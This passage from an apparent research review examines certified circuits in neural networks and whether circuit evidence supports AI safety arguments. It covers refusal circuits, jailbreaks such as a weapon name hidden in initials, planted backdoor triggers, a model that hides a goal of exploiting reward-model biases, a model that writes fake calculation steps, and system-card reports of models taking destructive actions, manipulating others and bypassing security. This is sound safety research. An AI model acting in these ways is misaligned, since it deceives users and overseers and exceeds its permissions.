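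Hadad and colleagues combine the model and a copy of the circuit into one network and feed both the same input, so that an ordinary verifier can check whether their outputs ever differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the circuit instead runs on the fixed reference input, while the model runs on any input in *Z* and passes its activations to the circuit's ablated components.

A greedy search much like ACDC finds the circuits, but it removes a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit would still agree with the model.

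### Certified circuits in image networks

The experiments covered four tasks: recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and guiding a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet). For each, Hadad and colleagues ran the greedy search twice, once checking agreement only on sampled images and once checking it with the verifier. The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other tasks.

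| Task | Components in model | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the certified circuits agreed with the model over the set of inputs, as they must by construction. The percentages leave out the 1 to 5 percent of sampled circuits for which the verifier ran out of time. Certification added only one to three components on average, which suggests that a guarantee doesn't always require a much larger circuit.

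But each guarantee covers only three images and tiny changes to them, which for CIFAR-10 are almost invisible. When Hadad and colleagues raised the permitted change per pixel on MNIST from 0.005 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits held at 0.05. The certified circuit for the wider region therefore contained most of the network, much as a static slice of a dense network does.

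The main experiments also bounded the error in only one output, which was the correct class's logit in the classification tasks. A circuit could pass while the other logits were far off, so the certificate doesn't guarantee that the circuit and the model choose the same class. On MNIST, the researchers also tried bounding the error in every logit by 4. The certified circuits then averaged 28.1 neurons, and only 6 percent of the sampled circuits met this bound. A harm score that subtracts one logit from another would need this kind of bound or a direct bound on the difference.

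In the patching experiments, the certified circuits again held in every case, unlike many of those found with zero or mean ablation. The search took 715 seconds on MNIST and about an hour and a half on CIFAR-10, where the final check timed out for 31 percent of the uncertified circuits. On MNIST, the certified circuits were smaller, averaging 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zero ablation and 19.2 for mean ablation, probably because the replacement values came from almost identical images and so were close to the model's own.

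The combined network contains the whole model, so a verifier that can prove agreement can probably also check the safety property on the model directly, which is a smaller problem. In that case, the circuit is unnecessary for that one claim. It could still help if people need to read it to decide what to check, or if the developer wants to check many claims, since one proof of agreement supports all claims about the same output and region.

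#### Stability is a different guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify something else: that the circuit stays the same when someone edits the set of examples used to find it. Their method deletes each example with probability *p*, runs an existing circuit finder on what remains, and repeats this many times. A component is certified as in the circuit if the finder includes it in more than a proportion τ of runs, and certified as out if the finder excludes it that often. The method leaves undecided components out. With high confidence, every certified decision survives any

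*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*⌋

insertions, deletions or substitutions. If *p* and τ are both 0.9, *r* is 4.

The resulting circuits had up to 80 percent fewer edges on language tasks at equal or better accuracy, and they also transferred better to unusual images. But a circuit can be stable and still wrong. If the finder always drops the trigger in the toy network because no example contains it, the method certifies the decision to drop it. The guarantee then implies that adding up to four prompts with the trigger wouldn't change that decision, although for a safety argument one such prompt ought to be enough to change it.

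### Tests that extra components can't break

A test of agreement is monotone if adding more of the model's components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. Ordinary tests with fixed replacement values are not monotone. In the XOR network described earlier, the circuits {*v*₁} and {*v*₂, *v*₄} are both correct under zero ablation, but their union is wrong.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotone under three conditions:

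1. It covers every input in *Z* together with every set of replacement values that the model produces on a region *Z′*.
2. *Z′* contains *Z*.
3. Values combine freely, meaning that if some components can take one set of values and other components another set, all of those values can occur together.

The proof uses the fact that adding a component to the circuit replaces the component's patched value with the value it computes on the current input. Under these conditions, the test of the smaller circuit already included that value, so the larger circuit can produce only outputs that have already passed the test.

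The XOR network shows why the third condition matters. Suppose both regions contain all four inputs, and the replacement values come from the model's run on any one of them. The circuit {*v*₁} passes, because *v*₂ and *v*₃ still have equal values and cancel, as do *v*₄ and *v*₅. The circuit {*v*₂, *v*₄} passes too, because the values of the omitted components again cancel. But their union fails, because it outputs the value that *x*₂ had in the run that supplied the replacement values. If the replacement values can combine freely, *v*₂ can be 1 while *v*₃ is 0, and both small circuits fail. The smallest circuit that passes then contains every component except *v*₆, which is always 0.

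The third condition, taken literally, fails in almost any network with several layers, because the first layer's values determine the second's. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues still found no circuit smaller than the minimum size that monotonicity implies, so the failure may not matter much in practice. To guarantee that the test is monotone, a tester can let each component's replacement value range independently over an interval that contains every value the component could compute when its inputs range over their own intervals. This also makes the test harder to pass.

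Under a monotone test, two circuits can be merged without losing either one's guarantee. Suppose one circuit passes on one region and a second passes on another, with the same intervals and the same δ. The merged circuit contains both, so it passes on both regions. A developer could then extend a guarantee one region at a time, which isn't possible with circuits that only match the model under a particular ablation.

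Monotonicity also affects how far the greedy search can shrink a circuit. Suppose a model's output is ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) + *x*. Removing either ReLU alone changes the output, so under zero ablation the search keeps both, although removing both would change nothing. With a monotone test, the search always reaches a minimal circuit, from which no component or group of components can be removed. Being minimal makes the circuit easier to read but no sounder, since the full model has a δ of 0 even though it isn't minimal.

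### Checking candidate slices

Software engineers have also removed parts of a program and proved that the rest behaves the same. *SemSlice* (Beckert, Bormer and colleagues) presents a tool that proposes candidate slices of C programs and checks each with a relational verifier, which proves that two programs behave alike. In one example, a loop sets `x` to `h` on every pass except the last, when it sets `x` to 42. The program then returns `x`. The assignment `x = h` never affects the result, but a slicer that only traces dependences has to keep it, because dependences don't show that the last pass always takes the other branch.

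SemSlice removes the assignment and verifies the result by following the original and sliced programs through the loop together. It looks for a relation that holds between them after every pass. Here it finds that the loop counters match and that either at least one pass remains or `x` has the same value in both programs. When the loop ends, no pass remains, so the values of `x` must be equal.

This proof doesn't have to establish that `x` is 42. Proving that two similar programs agree can be easier than proving what either one computes, and the same may be true of a circuit and its model, since they share most of their weights. That would be a reason to prove agreement first instead of checking the safety property directly on the model. Hadad and colleagues didn't compare these two approaches, so their timings don't show which is easier.

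SemSlice can propose candidates in three ways. On the example above, which compiles to 19 statements, they gave these results:

| Method | Checks | Time | Statements left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every combination | 4,065 | 118 s | 15 |
| Remove one statement at a time | 7 | under 1 s | 16 |
| Start small and add statements after each counterexample | 2 | under 1 s | 18 |

Removing one statement at a time has the same weakness as the greedy circuit search. It can't delete the pair `x = x + 50` and `x = x - 50`, because deleting either alone changes the result. Starting small seems more promising for circuits, since each counterexample is an input on which the current circuit is wrong. Trying every combination works in practice only up to about 20 statements, and the tool can't yet handle bit operations, complicated memory structures or deep chains of function calls.

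### Shrinking a network so that it errs in one direction

If the way someone shrinks a network fixes the direction of the error, no verifier has to examine the full model. The merging method of Elboher and colleagues does this by combining only neurons that push the output the same way. Consider two neurons with inputs between 0 and 1:

*n*₁ = ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂),  *n*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂),  *y* = *n*₁ + *n*₂.

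Both neurons raise *y*, so the method can merge them. The merged neuron takes the larger incoming weight for each input and the sum of the outgoing weights, so the small network computes 2 · ReLU(2*x*₁ + *x*₂).

*Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) adds a second operation, Freeze, which replaces a neuron's value with a constant chosen so that the output can never fall. Since *n*₂ raises the output and is at most 2, freezing it at 2 gives *n*₁ + 2.

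The table compares both operations with two that have no fixed direction. Mean ablation replaces *n*₂ with 1, its average over the four inputs. *DeepAbstract* (2020) merges neurons whose activations are close on a data set, keeping one and adding the other's outgoing weight to that of the kept neuron. The activations of *n*₁ and *n*₂ aren't close, but merging them this way and keeping *n*₁ would give 2*n*₁.

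| *x*₁, *x*₂ | Original | Merged | *n*₂ frozen | *n*₂ mean-ablated | 2*n*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The outputs of the merged and frozen networks are never below the original's. The mean-ablated network matches the original on two inputs and has a smaller average error than the other two, but its output is too low at (1, 1). If any output above 2.5 were harmful, checking the mean-ablated network would miss the harm at that input.

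Freezing is enough to prove that *y* never exceeds 4, because *n*₁ is at most 2. The merged network's output exceeds 4 at (1, 1) although the original's does not, so the algorithm would have to split the neuron again. Such errors can be large. In an example from *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), the original network outputs −6 on an input where the merged network outputs 6. Splitting one merged neuron lowers the merged network's output to 1.

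*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) merges neurons that have similar ranges over the input region, instead of relying on directions. It replaces their joint effect on the next layer with an interval guaranteed to contain it. A proof that the reduced network has no violation therefore also applies to the original.

These reductions can save a great deal of time. On 90 aircraft collision-avoidance checks, Elboher and colleagues' method solved 58 within the 20-hour limit, while the same verifier without merging solved 35. On the checks that both solved, the median time fell from almost 18 hours to about 17 minutes. In the solved cases, the method's networks averaged 385 nodes, compared with 310 in the originals, because the method first splits neurons into several copies. On another 900 checks, which tested small changes to the input, the reduced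 networks averaged 104 nodes and the method was usually much faster, but it solved 805 cases, compared with 893 without merging.

Ordinary circuit finders, by contrast, don't ensure that the error always goes in one direction. The one-directional method would need new rules to work on transformers, because it relies on every activation function rising with its input, and GELU falls over part of its range. Attention heads are also a problem because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, so the same component can raise the output on one prompt and lower it on another.

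### Proofs built from an explanation

Understanding a transformer's mechanism may be another way to get a guarantee. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP or layer normalisation. The models were right on 99.92 percent of sequences on average. In each model, the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to.

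The researchers turned this explanation into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a model's weights. Where the explanation doesn't cover part of the model, the programs assume the values that would hurt accuracy most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. A proof about harm would assume the values that raise the harm score most, much as Freeze does for a single neuron.

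| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | 2^47 |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 95.3% | 2^25 |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2^21 |
| The same, without a trick for tightening the bounds | 34.9% | 2^21 |

The second proof works because, in this architecture, the model must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences built from the same numbers. The proof takes about four million times less computation than running every sequence, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower.

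An accuracy of 95.3 percent is still far from a safety property. Of the 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, the model could be wrong on nearly 800,000. But the proof also identifies the sequences it covers, so someone could run the model on the rest, although a larger model would have too many left to run.

More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to judge any mechanistic explanation, with the bound measuring its accuracy and the proof's length measuring its simplicity. This test is stricter than a faithfulness score because it uses worst-case values for the unexplained parts instead of average ones.

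The main obstacle is that a proof must allow for small unexplained errors adding up. The matrix that determines where the head attends is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues could approximate the product well with a single pattern. When they approximated the factors separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If that is right, the problem would get worse with every layer. They suggest replacing the worst-case bound with a heuristic estimate of the typical case, but this would no longer cover the rare inputs that a safety property must cover.

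### How hard the search is, and how large a network can be

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons. Deciding whether there is a circuit with at most *u* neurons that gives the network's output on one particular input is NP-complete. It is easy to check a proposed circuit by running it, but there is no known efficient way to find one in general. Deciding whether there is a circuit of that size that matches the network on every input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers believe is harder because even checking a proposed circuit involves a search over inputs. The difficulty remains for shallow networks, and approximating the size of the smallest circuit is also hard.

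It is easy to find a circuit that matches the model on a given input and has at least one neuron whose removal breaks the match. Some or all of the rest of the circuit may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC and similar methods do well because they are suited to this easier problem. They also think the gap between matching on one input and matching on all inputs partly explains why circuits that pass tests can fail elsewhere.

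These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. A safety argument can also accept a circuit that is larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues describe a binary search that gives up most of the minimality but needs far fewer checks. It would need about 15 checks for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, but each check would require a proof about the model over a whole region of inputs.

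In February 2026, Hadad and colleagues reported that the best verifiers could handle networks with around a million parameters and routinely certified moderately large image networks, but that transformers remained a major challenge. The largest network in their own experiments, a traffic-sign network, has about 273,000 parameters, judging by its layer sizes. The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied have about 8,300 parameters, while GPT-2 small has 124 million.

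Text also needs a different kind of region than images do, because a token can't change slightly the way a pixel can. A small box around a prompt's embeddings may contain no other prompt. For prompts written as templates, a verifier could use a box large enough to contain the embeddings of every word allowed in each slot, so that a proof would cover every prompt the template can produce. But the box would also contain a vast number of vectors that don't correspond to any word, and the circuit might disagree with the model on some of those even if it agreed on every real prompt.

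## Circuits for refusal, hidden triggers and concealed goals in language models

Nobody can yet certify a circuit in a language model of the size that people use, so the evidence about harmful behaviour in these models comes from ablation and patching on example prompts. Researchers have looked at how models refuse harmful requests, how a hidden trigger changes their behaviour, and how a concealed goal affects their answers. Whether the resulting circuits can support a safety argument depends on four questions:

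1. Does the circuit preserve the harmful behaviour itself or a proxy, such as the first token of a refusal?
2. Which prompts and replacement values did the researchers use?
3. Could the parts they cut lead to missed harms, or only to false alarms?
4. Did they test the circuit on inputs where the model itself fails?

### Refusal

For refusal, the domain *D* is a set of harmful requests, and the forbidden set *B* contains every answer that gives the requested help. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter condition, that every answer to a harmful request must belong to a set of refusals. A nonsense answer fails this condition because it isn't a refusal, but it is outside *B* because it doesn't give the requested help.

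Two findings from 2024 suggested that a small part of a model might control refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations. Suppressing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Wei and colleagues found that pruning a small share of the weights could remove much of a model's refusal while leaving its general abilities largely intact. Both findings show that refusal needs some small part of the model, but a safety argument has to show that nothing outside that part can make the model comply.

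Later work complicates the single-direction account of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes research from 2025 in which many directions could control refusal and a model represented the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. Under some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal), the model still represented the request as harmful but answered it anyway. A circuit that preserves only the recognition of harm would therefore look safe on those prompts, even though the full model answers them.

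Yu and colleagues extracted a refusal circuit and ran it without the rest of the model. They used 100 examples to train a mask that switches attention heads and MLP neurons on or off, setting those switched off to zero. The circuit kept 0.32 percent of the heads and 1.38 percent of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 0.87 percent of the heads and 9.1 percent of the neurons in Qwen-3-8B. They also searched for components whose removal would disable refusal. Another model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether each complete answer was harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on prompts from the training dataset and on AgentHarm, a separate test of requests to AI agents.

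| Model and prompts | Full model | Refusal circuit alone | Model with refusal components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, training dataset | 0.8 | 0.0 | 96.9 |
| Llama, AgentHarm | 7.9 | 0.0 | 81.5 |
| Qwen, training dataset | 0.3 | 2.3 | 99.2 |
| Qwen, AgentHarm | 6.3 | 7.8 | 94.2 |

Yu and colleagues take the zeros for Llama as evidence that the circuit is sufficient for safe behaviour, but they are a reason for caution in using the circuit to argue that the full model is safe. The model gave harmful answers to 7.9 percent of the AgentHarm prompts and the circuit gave none, so the circuit reproduced none of the model's failures. For Qwen, the two rates are close, but they don't show whether the circuit and the model fail on the same prompts, so the circuit could miss anywhere from none to all of the model's failures.

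A circuit can also produce a low rate of harmful answers without behaving like the model. The stated condition for the refusal circuit concerns only harmful requests, so a program that refused every request would satisfy it. A broken network can also have a low rate of unwanted behaviour. In one variant of a related experiment, Yu and colleagues trained the masks without a technique that keeps each switch fully on or off. The unwanted behaviour and accuracy on maths problems both fell to 0 percent, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell to 25.9 percent, about what guessing would give. They attribute the low rate of unwanted behaviour to the collapse of the model. Tests of a refusal circuit should therefore also check that it answers harmless requests as the model does.

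The components that are enough for refusal also differ from those whose removal disables it. In Llama, the circuit that ran alone had about a tenth as many attention heads as the set Yu and colleagues removed, so most of the removed heads can't have been in the circuit.

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) suppressed the refusal direction in the outputs of selected attention and MLP blocks in four models, then counted harmful answers to 512 test prompts. Suppressing it in 10 to 13 blocks, or 28 to 48 percent of the components before a chosen layer, had 88 to 101 percent of the effect of suppressing it in the residual stream. Suppressing it only in the other components produced harmful answers to 1.6 and 3.3 percent of prompts in two models, but to 17.8 percent in Mistral Small and 34.6 percent in Qwen3-4B. Refusal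 in those last two models evidently depends on more than the selected blocks.

The preserved quantity in this experiment is the effect of disabling refusal. This helps locate the source of refusal on prompts the model normally refuses, but it doesn't explain why the model complies with other harmful requests. The components are also larger than those of Yu and colleagues, so the two papers' percentages don't measure the same thing.

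Setting components that support refusal to zero tends to cause only false alarms, but some components work against refusal. Siu and colleagues found MLPs that reduce the refusal direction, and *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies a small fraction of attention heads in reasoning models that strongly suppress refusal. A search for components that help the model refuse would discard these heads, so tests of the pruned circuit could miss harmful behavior.

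Other studies of refusal heads measure the behaviour less directly. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) used a classifier to compute a refusal score from the model's activations, and found that removing selected heads lowered the score more than removing random heads did. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) measured refusal along a refusal direction and found a similar effect for the top five heads in each of three models, but concluded that this doesn't establish a complete causal circuit. These results show that the heads matter, but they don't provide a tolerance for the harmfulness of an answer.

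### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic have traced refusal in a production model with a different method. They replace part of the model with units that are easier to interpret, then look for a circuit among those units. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, a set of artificial neurons called features that together approximate the outputs of the model's MLPs. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable concept, whereas an ordinary neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. They then built a replacement model that uses the features in place of the MLPs.

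The replacement model only roughly approximates the original. For an 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so easy predictions didn't inflate the figure.

To study a particular prompt *p*, the researchers make the match exact in two steps. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at the values they have in the original model on *p*. They also add an error term at every layer and token position:

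*e*(*p*) = *y*(*p*) − *ŷ*(*p*),

where *y* is the real MLP output and *ŷ* is the output of the features. The sum *ŷ*(*p*) + *e*(*p*) then equals *y*(*p*) by definition. Suppose that for one entry of the output the MLP produces 10 and the features produce 7, so the error term is 3. If on another prompt the MLP produces 12 and the features 4, the old error term gives 7 instead of 12. The tolerance is therefore zero on *p* and unknown everywhere else, which makes this an extreme case of a dynamic slice.

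An exact match on *p* is also no evidence that the features are right. With no features, the error terms would equal the MLP outputs and the match would still be exact.

An attribution graph shows how the active features, the error terms and the prompt tokens affect one another and the output. Because the frozen parts can't change, the input to each feature is the sum of its incoming edges. An edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the value *a_s* · *w_st*, the activation of *s* multiplied by the strength of the connection. Pruning typically removes about 90 percent of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20 percent.

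Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much the error terms leave unexplained. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to an error term. The completeness score gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs come mostly from features. In the 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million features scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, reports corresponding scores of about 0.8 and 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Neither score bounds the difference between the original model and its replacement on a new prompt.

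#### Refusal traced from one token

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. They got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from those prompts.

In one example, a user asks for an advertisement recommending cleaning with two household products that produce a toxic gas when mixed. Claude's refusals usually open with "I", so the researchers traced that token. In such refusals, features for particular dangers activate more general features for harmful requests, which promote the refusal. In graphs for 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features consistently influenced the model's refusals.

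The first token is a limited proxy for refusal. In one jailbreak from the same study, the prompt hid the name of a weapon in the initials of other words. The model spelled out the name, gave a sentence of instructions and only then refused. A score for whether the answer opens with "I" wouldn't distinguish this partial compliance from a refusal that opens with a different word.

The graph showed how the model had produced the name letter by letter without representing the whole word. It couldn't show why the refusal features had stayed inactive, because it contained only active features. The researchers guessed that the model hadn't connected the weapon with the request to make one. When they strongly activated a feature for that combination, the model refused at once. This test is useful on an input where the model fails, but someone had to guess which of millions of inactive features to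 try.

Leaving inactive features out of a graph can also hide a trigger. In the toy refusal network, *r* = ReLU(*s* − *t*) and *y* = *s* − *r*. When a harmful request includes the trigger, the refusal unit *r* is 0, so a graph of the active units would omit it. The trigger *t* acts only through *r*, so it would no longer be connected to the output, and the graph would show the harmful request as the only cause of the harmful answer. A dynamic slice of the gzip program omitted the faulty line for the same reason.

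Error terms can also hide the cause of a refusal. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with irregular capitals and scrambled words, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Because attention is frozen, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists this as a limitation of the method.

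#### Do the features follow the model's own steps?

Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in the original model and in the replacement model for that prompt. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. The graphs still predicted fairly well which features affect which others, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

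*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes one way a circuit can misrepresent a model's intermediate steps. In a toy model with a known mechanism, a cross-layer transcoder produced the right output but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step paths. The usual penalty for having many active features encouraged this. A safety argument based on such a circuit could miss a trigger that acts at one of the omitted steps.

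Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) question in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* whether learned features are a better basis than neurons. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear correction for the result. The sparsified MLPs matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, although the transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs more accurately. Much of the transcoders' extra accuracy is therefore irrelevant to the model's predictions.

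At least about half of the feature activity in late layers came from features that closely matched a single neuron. These features tended to reappear when the researchers repeated the training, and they responded to small changes in the input much as the MLP did. The other features reappeared less reliably and matched the MLP's responses poorly. In one dictionary of about a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in a second training run, although those were active more often than most. A second dictionary might therefore lead to a different explanation of the same refusal. A simple check before relying on one feature in a safety argument is to repeat the training and see whether the feature reappears.

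### Hidden triggers

If the trigger is known, *D* contains every ordinary prompt with the trigger added, and *B* contains the outputs the attacker wants. A claim that the model has no trigger at all requires *D* to contain every ordinary prompt combined with every possible trigger, which is too many prompts to test.

Yu and colleagues planted three triggers by fine-tuning models on 1,000 examples, a tenth of which contained the trigger. They then used masks to find neurons whose removal would disable the trigger. The table gives the results for Llama, where success means the trigger had its intended effect.

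| Trigger and effect | Neurons removed | Success on the same dataset | Success on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase makes the model refuse ordinary requests | 0.42% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0.4% |
| A short string makes it answer harmful requests | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% |
| A poetic style makes it misclassify text | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% |

The reductions are large for such small edits, and the models kept most of their general abilities. But the trigger for harmful answers still worked on about one prompt in eighteen, so the edited model doesn't have the safety property. The poetic trigger was harder to remove, perhaps because a style has no fixed wording.

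For the first trigger, Yu and colleagues also ran a small circuit alone. It kept about 1.7 percent of Llama's neurons, reproduced the effect on every triggered prompt and almost never produced it on clean ones. This is better evidence than the refusal circuit provides, because the training and the test both covered prompts with and without the trigger.

The circuit may still be a poor guide to how the full model works. Its reported overlap with the repaired model, in which the trigger doesn't work, is also 1.70 percent of the neurons. If both figures count the same units, nearly every neuron in the trigger circuit is still present in the repaired model. The neurons that produce the effect on their own would then be almost entirely different from those that disable it when removed. Yu and colleagues instead interpret the small overlap as evidence that the trigger is separate from normal abilities.

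Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied a trigger that a model's developers had planted during its original training. In Gaperon-8B, three Latin words, which make up nine tokens, cause the model to continue an English text in French. The researchers chose a harmless effect partly because it is easier to measure. Their score *L* is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones, at the last position of the prompt. They corrupted the trigger, restored one component's original activation at a time and calculated

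recovery = (*L*_restored − *L*_corrupted) / (*L*_original − *L*_corrupted).

On 100 prompts, the effect had three stages:

- In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine the trigger's tokens at the last position. No head recovers more than about 3 percent of the effect, and the top ten together recover 20 to 25 percent.
- Through the middle layers, the signal stays at that position. Classifiers trained to recognise French label the text as English for most of these layers.
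- The last MLP turns the signal into French. It alone recovers about 62 percent.

An attention layer in the middle of the model also recovers 22 percent on average, though the figure varies greatly between prompts. The percentages add up to more than 100 because restoring components one at a time can count the same effect twice. They don't measure how well these components would reproduce the behaviour if everything else were ablated.

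Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with random noise, but this often made the model write broken text, so they repeated the main measurements with common English words. The result for the last MLP changed by no more than about 3 percentage points, but restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1 percent with noise and 47 percent with words. The output stage of the circuit is therefore well supported, while the evidence for the early stage, which detects the trigger, depends more on the choice of replacement.

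A safety claim also has to allow for variants of the trigger, which a test with only the original phrase would not cover. Four of the five other orders of the three words still worked at least 96 percent of the time, and the fifth, the complete reversal, worked 70 percent of the time.

Gaperon has a second trigger, which switches the output to German. The same methods produced only noisy, uninterpretable results for it, and Kulumba and colleagues suggest this is because the model had seen too little German. They knew what this trigger was and still couldn't find its circuit, so a failure to find a circuit for an unknown trigger would be even weaker evidence that there is none.

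Triggers may also share components with normal behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compares the heads that matter most for a trigger with those that matter most for ordinary text in the target language. Kulumba and colleagues found that the last layer processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike. A circuit found on ordinary French text could therefore include the stage that writes French but omit the heads that detect the trigger, so it would look complete on its test prompts without capturing the harmful behaviour.

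### Concealed goals and deception

A concealed goal is difficult to write as a set of forbidden outputs, because whether an answer reflects the goal can depend on why the model gave it. A poem with an extra verse is fine if the user asked for one. A developer can instead make a testable claim about one symptom of the goal, though the claim covers only that symptom. For instance, *D* could contain requests for a one-line poem, and *B* could contain the answers that add an unrequested verse.

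Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model had also learned to hide this goal when asked about it. Its training data described many such biases, but training rewarded it for acting on only some. It began to act on others too, so any list of the behaviors this goal produced was likely to be incomplete.

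The researchers found a feature that represents the biases. It was active in all 100 short dialogues between a person and an assistant, but in only 1 of 100 cases when they presented the same text without the dialogue format. They identified several related features and tested what happened when they suppressed the group:

- The probability that the model would start an unrequested verse fell from about 48 to 12 percent.
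- After a question about law schools, the share of answers that told the user to call the emergency services fell from 42 to 6 percent, and the share that encouraged the user to vote fell from 56 to 0 percent.
- When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model said "vegetables" instead of "chocolate".

These tests measured actual answers in cases where the model was known to misbehave, which are the right cases to test. But they don't show that the features account for every effect of the goal. In the soup example, stronger paths to "chocolate" bypassed these features, apparently because training had directly rewarded chocolate in recipes. A circuit of only the goal features would omit those paths and could miss the behaviour in other recipes.

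The choice of replacement value also matters here. If the feature for the biases has about the same value in every dialogue, a circuit finder that uses mean or resampling ablation could leave it out of the circuit, and a reader would see no sign of the goal. Zero ablation would remove the goal's influence and could make the circuit look safer than the model.

The researchers also knew the goal in advance, and the transcoder's training data included the text that described the biases. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding would have a harder task.

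We can make a more precise claim about models that misrepresent their own reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation it couldn't do and told it the answer the user had found. The written steps looked like a calculation, but the graph showed the model working backwards from the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the steps led to the new one. The suggestion made no difference when the model was asked for a square root it could compute.

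The corresponding claim is about pairs of runs. *D* contains pairs of prompts that differ only in the suggested answer, and *B* contains pairs of outputs whose conclusions follow the suggestions. Testing this claim doesn't require a circuit, but the graph explains how the suggestion affected the written steps. It doesn't explain why the model attended to the suggestion, because the attention patterns are frozen.

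### Circuit evidence in system cards and safety cases

A system card reports a developer's tests of a model, and a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's 2026 system cards make some use of interpretability. In February's card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that it "experimented with" attribution graphs and other methods as practical tools in its alignment assessment. This claim describes how Anthropic investigated the model, and it doesn't require a circuit to match the model on every input.

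The June card for Mythos 5 makes a stronger claim about the model's internal state. Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Tests had already found the behaviour that this claim explains, so the evidence for the behaviour would stand even if the explanation were wrong.

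Interpretability can also help find such behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in the April card for Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that flagged training transcripts when certain features were unusually active. The system found episodes in which the model manipulated others or bypassed security. The full model produced those transcripts, so nobody had to justify replacing it with a circuit. The system can still miss an episode if the relevant feature is absent from the dictionary or stays inactive.

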